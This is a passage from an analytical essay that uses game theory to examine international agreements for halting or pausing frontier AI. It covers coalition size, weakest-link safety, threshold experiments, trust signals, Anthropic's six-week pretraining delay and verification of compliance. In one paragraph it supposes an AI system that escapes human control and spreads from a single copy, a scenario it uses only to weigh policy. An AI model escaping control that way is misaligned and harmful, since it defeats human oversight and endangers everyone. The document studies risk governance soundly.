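One apparent remedy is a minimum participation clause, under which obligations take effect only once a stated number of states has joined. If the clause requires all ten, any state that refuses blocks the agreement and gets 0 instead of 6.5, so each prefers to join. But if nine sign and one holds out, the nine can still get 5.5 each by halting, so they have good reason to rewrite the clause. A holdout that foresees this will stay out and collect 9. A clause set at four is credible because three states would do better to abandon the halt.

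If the game is repeated, any number of sufficiently patient states can in theory sustain a halt by all threatening to run their systems permanently after a single defection. Barrett objects that states can renegotiate, and that they would drop a threat this costly once someone had defected. He studies a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which the defector must halt alone for as long as it cheated, while the others run. Among four states, each of the three punishers gets 1 from the defector's lone halt and would get 0.5 by forgiving it, so they carry out the punishment. Among ten, each would get 1 by punishing and 6.5 by forgiving, so the defector can expect to be forgiven and the threat doesn't deter it. This strategy can therefore sustain a halt among at most four states, the same limit as before.

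Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) argues that an agreement that deters states from staying out needs no further penalty to make its members comply. The most a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a punishment strong enough to keep it in is also strong enough to make it obey. This is too optimistic for a shutdown order, because Barrett's model lets every state see what the others are doing, whereas a state that secretly runs a copy faces no punishment until somebody finds it. Barrett also warns that free riding may still weaken a treaty that every state has joined, if the negotiators kept everyone in by asking for very little. For example, all ten states might sign an order that stops the training of new models but leaves the existing ones running.

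The exact size of the stable coalition depends on the model. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published an example based on Barrett's early work in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, a choice that in AI would most closely resemble a limit on use. The stable coalition has three members and raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Harstad's (2024) survey of this research, *On International Cooperation*, shows why stable coalitions in such models have at most three members. Members cut more as the group grows, so what a country saves by leaving rises faster than what it loses when the others cut less in response.

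Actual treaties often have far more members than that. Harstad describes a model that can produce larger groups, in which countries also invest in clean technology and decide how long their agreement lasts. If a member deserts, the rest sign only a short agreement and hope it will return. In the meantime they invest little, because a country that already has clean energy will be pressed to accept tighter limits in the next round. The deserter also suffers from the extra pollution, which makes deserting less attractive. However, the model's results are very sensitive to its inputs. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, up to 21 can form a stable coalition when clean technology costs about the same as using less energy, but only four can when it costs twice as much. A shutdown order would benefit from this mechanism only if the states that halted their AI system had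 something comparable to invest in, such as safer substitutes for it.

### When one running copy is enough

The analysis so far has assumed that each state's halt removes part of the danger. If a single running copy could cause the catastrophe, nine states halting would protect nobody while a tenth kept running its copy. Safety is then what economists call a weakest-link good, because the least careful state determines how safe everyone is. Leicht's warning that one company's refusal would leave "almost as much risk" is close to this case.

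Suppose safety is worth 10 to each state, but only if all ten halt, and the cost of halting is still 3.5. A full halt is again worth 6.5 to each state. The two cases differ only when fewer than ten states halt.

| States that halt | Each halt helps: halter / runner | All must halt: halter / runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 / 1 | −3.5 / 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 / 4 | −3.5 / 0 |
| 9 | 5.5 / 9 | −3.5 / 0 |
| 10 | 6.5 / – | 6.5 / – |

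In the weakest-link case, a state that abandons a full halt gains 3.5 but loses safety worth 10, so it stays. If no state is halting, a state that starts alone loses 3.5 and gains no safety, so it waits. Full halt and no halt are the only stable equilibria, which makes this another assurance game, now with ten players. No state can free ride, because a state gets safety only if it halts too.

A treaty suits this situation well because the ten states all prefer the same equilibrium and need only settle on it. An agreement among all ten is self-enforcing, because if one state left, the other nine would gain nothing by carrying on without it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) reaches the same conclusion about a climate threshold whose position everyone knows. If the loss from crossing it is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, the threat of catastrophe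 is enough to sustain a treaty with full participation.

In an intermediate case, safety requires any eight of the ten states to halt. If exactly eight halt, each of them gets 6.5 and would lose it by resuming, while the two that keep running get 10. This is an equilibrium, and so is no state halting. A halt by all ten is not, because any one state could resume without compromising safety. The states have to agree on which two may continue, and each wants to be one of them. Game theorists call safety in this case a threshold good.

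### Which case fits which system?

Only the host state decides whether a system runs, so a shutdown depends on one state, or perhaps two or three if others host systems of similar power. An order signed by a hundred governments could therefore fail because one host did not sign, while the signatures of the few host states could be enough for it to succeed.

For a jointly operated system, safety is a weakest-link good if each partner holds a complete copy of the weights and one copy is enough to cause disaster. But if the partners have divided the keys, any one of them can stop the system for all by withholding its own. No partner can then free ride, because none can run the model while another halts. In the example, every partner would give up 3.5 and gain 10, so any of them would have a reason to withhold its key. Partners who want this protection have to divide the keys before a crisis,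 while they still agree to share control.

Copied weights can produce either of the ten-state games, depending on the main danger. If it is fraud or cyberattacks, harm probably grows with the number of copies in use, so each halt helps and a coalition of four states is a modest but real achievement. If it is a system that escapes human control and spreads, one copy might be enough, and four states that halted would have lost a combined 14 with no benefit. Private groups may also hold copies, so even a halt by every government might be incomplete.

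States also differ in size, which the example ignores. Suppose that when either of two large states halts, every state gains 3 and the halting state loses 3.5. When any of eight small states halts, every state gains 0.5 and the halting state loses 1.75. The two large states get 2.5 each by halting together, and neither would halt alone, so their agreement is stable. The small states stay out because a halt by one of them would add only 1.5 to the combined payoff of the three members, less than the 1.75 it would lose. The two large states still provide 6 of the 10 units of safety that a halt by all ten would provide. If each halt helps in proportion to the state's size, partial compliance by the large states may be worth much more than one would expect from the number of signatures.

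### Leakage

A free rider gets safety that others pay for, and leakage brings it their business as well. Return to the weakest-link case, and suppose a lone defector gains x from each of the nine states that halt. It loses its share of the safety but collects 9x. Since a full halt is worth 6.5 to it, the halt survives only while

9x ≤ 6.5,

or while x is at most about 0.72. That is roughly a fifth of the 3.5 that each halted state gives up. If the defector can capture more than that, the ten states are no longer in an assurance game. At x = 1, the defector gets 9 and abandons the halt even though it destroys its own safety.

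If x stays the same as more states join, its upper limit falls from 6.5 with two states to 0.34 with twenty. Adding states with small AI markets would not have the same effect, because a defector could take little business from them.

The defector's gain also depends on how long it lasts. Once the defector resumes, the other nine are losing 3.5 each and getting no safety in return. They will restart as soon as they know, and the defector keeps the full 9x only until then. A state that defects in secret, or whose new customers are slow to go back, has much more to gain than one that defects openly in a market where users can switch within a day.

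When each halt helps, leakage also reduces the value of each one. Suppose a quarter of the activity that a halted state gives up moves to states that are still running. Each halt is then worth 0.75 instead of 1, and four members get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by halting, so their agreement collapses. At least five members are now needed, and each gains only 0.25. Leakage can therefore end a partial halt by making it pointless, without tempting any member to cheat. However, Barrett points out that leakage makes a threat of trade sanctions more believable, because states losing business to outsiders have their own reason to restrict trade with them.

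### The threshold experiments

The theory predicts that groups will cooperate if they know exactly where disaster begins, but not otherwise. Milinski and colleagues ran an early test, which Barrett discusses, with ten groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group's fund fell short of €120, each member had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. If all six paid €20, each would keep the other €20, whereas if nobody paid, each would keep €4 on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

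The players could not talk to one another, and Barrett thinks this is almost surely why so many groups failed. He calculates that if the six had signed a treaty and one then left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The sixth would have to choose between paying the last €36 and probably losing everything. That player could expect to keep €4 either way, down from €20 as a member, and so would not leave.

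In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let the players communicate. They put 400 students from the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, plus €20 in reserve to cover losses. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. If everyone bought 15 chips, each student ended with €32.50, and if nobody bought any, with €16. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. They played five practice rounds with changing partners and then once for money.

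With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In a second set of ten groups, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups succeeded. In a third set, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after the students had paid, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. No group bought enough to be safe, and nine of the ten did not even reach 100. The fourth set combined both uncertainties, and again no group was safe. Three groups reduced the chance of the loss to between 80% and 91%, but they also suffered it.

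Groups failed because students did not keep their pledges. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more, 15.8 chips on average, but bought 7.7, and 82% fell short of their pledge. Two of the ten groups that knew the threshold also failed, each because one of its ten students bought far fewer chips than promised.

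The incentives explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, buying the last 15 costs you €6 and saves you €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to you, and every chip also pays you €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group benefits if someone buys it, but no individual gains by buying it.

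The same calculation shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and its effect on the risk depends on the width of the range. Buying one pays if €15 divided by the width is at least €0.95, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with three narrower ranges and 300 more students.

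| Range of the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | The remaining groups | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | Both suffered the loss | 150.9 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | Six had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it | 153.5 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | All suffered the loss | 117.4 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | All suffered the loss | 112.9 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 77.2 |

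Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicted. In theory, purely self-interested players should buy nothing beyond the dividing line, but these groups of students bought between 77 and 117 chips on average. A later study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, notes that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

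### From students to states

The success rate of eight in ten does not predict how a treaty would do. The players were students who played once, anonymously, for about the price of a dinner. They had equal resources, knew one another's options, and could communicate only by posting numbers. Governments bargain for years, know whom they are dealing with, and can respond to what others do. They also answer to industries and voters, and may disagree about whether there is any danger. A negotiated agreement might succeed more often than an exchange of pledges, but ten governments with unequal costs might succeed less often than the students did.

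The comparison between treatments is more useful, because they differed only in whether a player's own contribution was likely to matter. A government would have reason to consider this too. Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned climate change to the students, so views about the climate can't explain the results, and the students' attitudes to risk had no discernible effect. The experiment was more forgiving than a weakest-link halt in one respect, since a generous student could buy extra chips to make up for one who contributed little, while no state can make up for another that doesn't halt.

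Nobody knows where the danger line for AI lies, or whether it depends on capability, the number of running copies, or something else. Suppose that in the ten-state example, the number of running copies needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each state that halts then cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 to every state because safety is worth 10. These are the payoffs of the original ten-state dilemma, in which only four states halt. Uncertainty about the line is therefore enough to turn the weakest-link game, in which all ten could have halted, back into that dilemma.

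The full halt can hold under a little uncertainty about the threshold. If the states know that the threshold is either one or two copies, a lone defector would save 3.5 but face a 50% risk, an expected loss of 5, so the halt holds. If the threshold could also be three, the risk falls to a third and the expected loss to 3.3, so the state defects. Leakage adds to the gain from defecting. At x = 0.2 it adds 1.8, and the halt fails even when the threshold is known to be one or two.

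Higher stakes make cooperation easier. In the experiment, if the loss had been €150 instead of €15, coordination would have been possible with a range up to 158 chips wide, which includes the range from 100 to 200. Among the ten states, if safety were worth 100, each running copy would reduce its owner's expected safety by 10 and earn it only 3.5, so every state would halt without an agreement. Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe is most harmful when governments think a catastrophe would be bad but bearable. Research that locates the threshold more precisely could change what those governments are willing to do, but only if it narrows the range enough. In the experiment, narrowing it from 135–165 to 140–160 didn't help any group avoid the loss.

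## The fear of halting first

A state can break a halt out of greed, because it does better running the system alone than halting with its rival (D exceeds H). It can also do so out of fear, because it expects its rival to run the system and would rather run it too than be the only one to halt (N exceeds E). In the two-state example that favoured running, D is 3.2, H is 2.5, N is 1.0 and E is 0.6, so a state has both motives. Running the system gains it 0.7 if its rival halts (greed) and 0.4 if its rival runs too (fear).

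Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, that a race for AI supremacy is misguided because the winner may gain unassailable military dominance while coming second "could mean annihilation". A government that accepts this view of the stakes but doesn't agree that the race is misguided will put D very high and E very low.

Suppose other states are certain to impose a penalty of 1.0 on any state that runs while its rival halts. (Whether they would is a separate problem.) D falls to 2.2, which is less than H, so a state that expects its rival to halt does better by halting too. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the penalty doesn't help a state that halts and then finds its rival running. N is still 1.0 and E is still 0.6, so a state that expects its rival to run will run too.

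### How confident a state has to be

Let p be the probability, in one state's estimation, that its rival will halt. With the penalty in place, the state expects 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) from halting and 2.2p + 1.0(1 − p) from running. Halting is better by 0.3 if the rival halts and worse by 0.4 if the rival runs. The state therefore halts if 0.3p is at least 0.4(1 − p), which means that p must be at least 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57%. In general, with D as the payoff after any penalty, the confidence a state needs is

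p* = (N − E) ÷ [(N − E) + (H − D)].

| Penalty on a lone defector | D after the penalty | Confidence needed to halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 57% |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 24% |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 15% |

A heavier penalty lowers the figure, but never to zero. The fear disappears only if E rises to N, so that a state loses nothing by halting while its rival continues.

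John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses the term "risk dominant" for the safer of two equilibria when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the equilibrium whose strategy is better for a player who thinks the other has a 50% chance of halting. With a penalty of 1.0, running is risk dominant, although both states would get 2.5 by halting and only 1.0 by running. Halting becomes risk dominant when the penalty exceeds 1.1, the sum of the original greed and fear. A penalty between 0.7 and 1.1 therefore makes cheating unprofitable but is still too small to make halting the safer choice for two states that are unsure of each other.

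Danger can partly replace a penalty. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal states, a winner-take-all prize and low uncertainty, the confidence required by the formula falls from 79% when the cost of lost control is 2 to 48% when it is 3 and 20% when it is 5. For Tan's example with a prize of 30, the formula gives 54%. Tan's pessimism comes from setting p at zero.

### Fear that feeds on itself

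The value of p depends partly on what the rival believes, and the rival has to make the same estimate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He was concerned with nuclear forces that could destroy each other on the ground, where a small advantage in striking first might start a war that neither side wanted.

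The same reasoning can undo a halt. Suppose a state will halt only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too, and it sees a 20% chance that the rival is determined to run regardless. That leaves 80%, which is enough. But suppose there is also a 15% chance that the rival is a more nervous government, one that halts only if it is more than 80% sure of its counterpart. Such a government also sees a 20% chance of facing a determined runner, so it will run, and the first state's confidence drops to 65%. If there is a further 10% chance that the rival needs more than 65% confidence, that kind of government will run as well, and the first state's confidence drops to 55%. The first state now runs, even though the chance that its rival ever meant to exploit it is still only 20%.

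Robert Jervis, a political scientist, studied a slower process in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When defence is easier and others can tell the difference, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

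An AI halt could easily fall into the bad category. A data centre that runs hospital software can also run the forbidden system, and a store of idle chips might be insurance or preparation for a breakout. If running that system in secret for a few weeks could produce a decisive lead, attack also has the advantage.

The dispute over chips already follows this pattern. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China and for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was restricting China's computing power at the same time. The controls are meant to guard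 Washington against a Chinese lead, but they lower E for Beijing, because a China with fewer chips would take longer to recover if it halted and the United States did not.

### What a gesture can prove

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, treats the problem as one of trust in a 2000 article and in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). By trust he means the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state has the preferences of a player in an assurance game, while an untrustworthy state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Both kinds will claim to be trustworthy, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose arms concessions and troop cuts in the late 1980s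 helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

To be convincing, a gesture has to make an exploiter lose more than a trustworthy state would, for instance by giving up the means of cheating later. Suppose a trustworthy state expects to suffer the penalty of 1.0 if it defects, while an exploiter expects to escape it. If a gesture persuades the rival to halt, the trustworthy state's payoff rises from 1.0 to 2.5 and the exploiter's from 1.0 to 3.2. The exploiter would give up as much as 2.2 to be believed and the trustworthy state only 1.5, so a gesture that simply wasted money would appeal more to exploiters.

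Kydd's model does this by splitting the game into two rounds. An exploiter can cheat in the first round, or cooperate then so that it can gain more by cheating in the second. Suppose the first round of a halt covers a share a of the stakes, and both states run for good if either is caught cheating in it. An exploiter that cheats at once gets 3.2a + 1.0(1 − a). If it waits, it gets 2.5a + 3.2(1 − a). Cheating at once is better only if a is above 76%. With these payoffs, a state learns little from a rival's cooperation in the first round unless that round covers most of the stakes, because an exploiter would cooperate too.

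### One doubtful member

The fear of halting first grows with the number of states. In the ten-state case where all must halt, each state gains 10 from safety and loses 3.5 by halting, so halting is worthwhile only if a state is at least 35% sure that all nine others will halt. If their decisions are independent, it needs to be 89% sure of each.

Suppose each of ten states is 95% sure that any other will halt. Each sees a 63% chance that the other nine all halt, which is enough for it to halt too. Then one state's government changes, and the others' confidence in it falls to 50%. For each of those nine states, the chance that all the others halt falls to 33%, so all nine prefer to keep their AI running. They still trust one another as much as before, and the state they doubt may have been planning to halt.

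Before it comes to that, states would probably hedge, for example by keeping an extra copy of the weights or leaving a team of engineers in place. Each hedge gives the other members a new reason to worry. A state that was 95% sure of its neighbour may be less sure once it learns that the neighbour has postponed dismantling its servers, even if the neighbour did so only because of the doubtful member.

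"Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure" (1990), by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Raymond Beil, reports experiments on this kind of game in which larger groups found it harder to coordinate. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but a player earned less by choosing above it, so all did best if all chose 7. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Unlike governments, the players couldn't talk, but they also faced no one who gained by cheating, so uncertainty about each other's choices was enough to make the large groups fail.

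### Who stops first, and how

If all states halt at the same moment, an agreement can't fail because each side is waiting for the other to go first. But each state would still be unsure whether the other had really shut down its servers. In the two-state game, the states already choose simultaneously, and each still needs 57% confidence that the other will halt.

Halting first can require less confidence in the rival, if the rival can see it. A trustworthy rival that sees a halt will halt too, because it gets 2.5 by halting and 2.2 by running on. The first state then gets 2.5 if the rival is trustworthy and 0.6 if it is an exploiter, compared with 1.0 if both go on running. It should halt if it thinks the chance of a trustworthy rival is at least 0.4 ÷ 1.9, or 21%. But halting second is better still, because the second state sees what its rival has done before it decides and never risks halting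 alone. Both may therefore wait for the other to halt first.

Small reciprocal steps limit the loss from halting first. Schelling recommended dividing a bargain into many parts so that each side can test the other's good faith at little risk. If two states split a halt into ten equal steps, a state betrayed at one step loses 0.04 instead of 0.4. But a state that plans to defect has a strong incentive to cooperate until near the end, so nine good steps are weak evidence about the tenth. Steps of equal size may also differ in importance, since shutting nine tenths of a state's data centres is a small concession if the last tenth can run the dangerous system.

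Conditional pledges, in which each state promises to halt if the other does, protect an honest state from halting alone. But both states can keep their pledges and never halt. An exploiter can also sign one without giving anything up, and someone has to verify that the condition has been met. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most players broke their pledges when they didn't know where the danger line was, even though no one had disguised their contributions.

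A state can also halt but keep the ability to restart. Suppose it notices a defection and resumes after a quarter of the period. It would get 0.6 for that quarter and 1.0 for the rest, so E rises to 0.9. Even if the defector gained as much as before, the required confidence would fall from 57% to 25%. How quickly a state can notice and catch up depends on verification. This remedy runs into the problem Jervis described, because the engineers, chips and stored weights that let a state answer a breakout would also let it attempt one. Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that disarmed states could still race to rearm, and that peace between them would depend on how much a head start was worth. By the same reasoning, a halt that both sides can reverse within days is safe only if a head start of a few days doesn't matter.

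### Anthropic's six weeks

No state has tried any of these remedies on AI, but one company has publicly restrained itself while its rivals were free to continue. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. This order makes sense for anyone afraid of halting first, because a company can show its rivals more without falling behind them.

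Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went a little further in November. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for fear that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), a LessWrong post titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, this delay is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

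The six-week delay will change much less than its length suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model for research on better models. If Anthropic kept that up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

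Three days is less than 2% of even a six-month lead, so Anthropic risked very little by delaying. By Kydd's standard the delay is a weak signal, since a company that meant to race could have done the same. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next phase. Another answered that employees would expose a sham, and a third pointed to steps that involved a greater sacrifice, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sceptical, noting that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, and that the bank supervisors to whom he compares the evaluators are backed by government penalties.

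Anthropic had doubted the value of stopping alone. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the missing wider deliberation. The third commenter thought this position rational. A company that sees an 80% chance of things going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a competitor's would expect to lower everyone's chances by dropping out. This is Tan's saviour premium again, and every competitor can make the same calculation about itself.

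Lifland would take a larger risk. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing. An American lead makes this kind of halt feasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But the lead is only a matter of months, and Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no country could manage alone.

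The American lead may last longer than it seems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for limiting domestic development first and extending the limits abroad later, since a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to draw on. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. If the agencies are right, an American halt would slow China too. The effect would be smaller if American companies managed to block the copying, because Chinese progress would then depend less on American models.

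### Can a pact do without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments could coordinate restraint without agreeing on values or a permanent speed limit. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. Verification would be imperfect, but good enough that cheating could be detected and would have serious consequences.

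In the terms used here, Wagman wants to raise p through inspection and lower D through penalties. She is right that a state doesn't have to believe in its rival's good intentions, but it still needs other grounds for expecting compliance. Even with a penalty of 2.0, a state needs to be 24% confident that its rival will comply, and a penalty on the defector doesn't compensate the state that halted. Warning signs pose another problem, because many would appear first inside a company. A government that wanted to continue could deny that anything had happened, and an honest one might look evasive while it checked.

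Statements from Washington and Beijing give little reason for confidence. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" sounds more like greed than fear. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes that China suspects American talk of safety is meant to lock it into second place, and that Beijing is also optimistic about managing the near-term risks. He expects little from the new channel for reporting incidents because China has difficulty sharing information during crises.

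In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed the value of AI for global competition. An outsider can't easily tell whether fear or greed is the stronger motive, because frightened and greedy governments behave alike as long as their rivals keep developing AI. The difference would show only if a government were offered a halt that it could see its rival keeping, because a frightened government would accept and a greedy one would find a reason to refuse.

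Neither government has made such an offer, and neither could currently prove that it was keeping its side. This is a reason to develop ways to prove compliance before any state has to halt. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Such preparations would place little burden on a state that had not yet halted, and would let a trustworthy government offer evidence of its compliance as well as its word.

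## Verification: how much detection deters cheating

A government can prove that it has halted only if its rival can check. The checks can deter cheating even if they miss most attempts, provided they catch enough of them early enough for the other side to respond.

Take the payoffs from the earlier examples, D = 3.2, H = 2.5, N = 1.0 and E = 0.6, and suppose one state secretly runs the system while its rival halts. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes too and both get N. If it finds out too late, or never, the defector gets D. Let q be the chance of timely detection. The defector expects qN + (1 − q)D, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

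q ≥ (D − H) ÷ (D − N).

With these numbers, q must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. This calculation assumes that the only punishment for cheating is that the rival stops holding back.

A state that defects anyway still has a 68% chance of success. The condition ensures that a government with these payoffs would rather comply if it calculates correctly. It gives little protection if the government miscalculates or the other side has misjudged its payoffs. If the rival values running alone at 5.0 instead of 3.2, the probability of detection, q, has to be about 63% to deter it.

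Unlike a penalty, timely detection also helps the betrayed state, which can resume, so it does more to ease the fear of halting first.

| Chance of timely detection | A lone defector expects | The betrayed state expects | Confidence needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 0.6 | No confidence is enough |
| 32% | 2.5 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.55 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.96 | 3% |

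A 50% chance of detection lowers the defector's payoff to 2.1, as would a penalty of 1.1. But with the penalty, a state has to be 50% confident that its rival will halt before it halts too, while with detection 33% confidence is enough. At a 32% chance of detection, the minimum that can deter cheating, a state would halt only if it were certain that its rival would, so two governments unsure of each other would want a chance well above 32%.

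### Plan A and the response window

Detection is timely if it leaves the complying states enough time to respond before the defector's lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this response window changes during a pause in AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the calculation as a test that any pause agreement must pass, and uses one detailed proposal as the main example.

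Plan A is the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, in *AI 2040*. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. All AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each keeps its newest computers where the other can destroy them.

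Plan A is much milder than a shutdown order because existing systems stay in use. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs more than six months to draw level. If its own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

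T = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + u),

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of it a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is down to 50 points, however, diffusion adds only 6.6, and the whole journey takes 12 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's estimates and worked out from them how much diffusion there must be. Nobody has measured it directly.

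The catch-up time is twelve months at the start of the pause and shrinks after that, because in the model installed computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is using it for research. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the beginning, which makes its research four times as fast. It can draw level in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. A promise to detect cheating within a year would therefore be adequate at the start but too slow by month 12, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

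The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which Gan's main example sets at zero.

### The floor and the ceiling on monitoring

The standard payoffs are Gan's. (In the paper's notation, D is T, H is C, N is R and E is S.) Gan assumes survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them runs alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if one runs and 40% if both run. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and halting subtracts 0.2. A mutual halt is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and the other payoffs follow in the same way.

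Monitors in the model discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this to be at least 32%, so

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (D − N) ÷ (H − N). A window of 12 months requires 0.032 findings a month. At that rate a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it, and the threat of detection would still just be enough.

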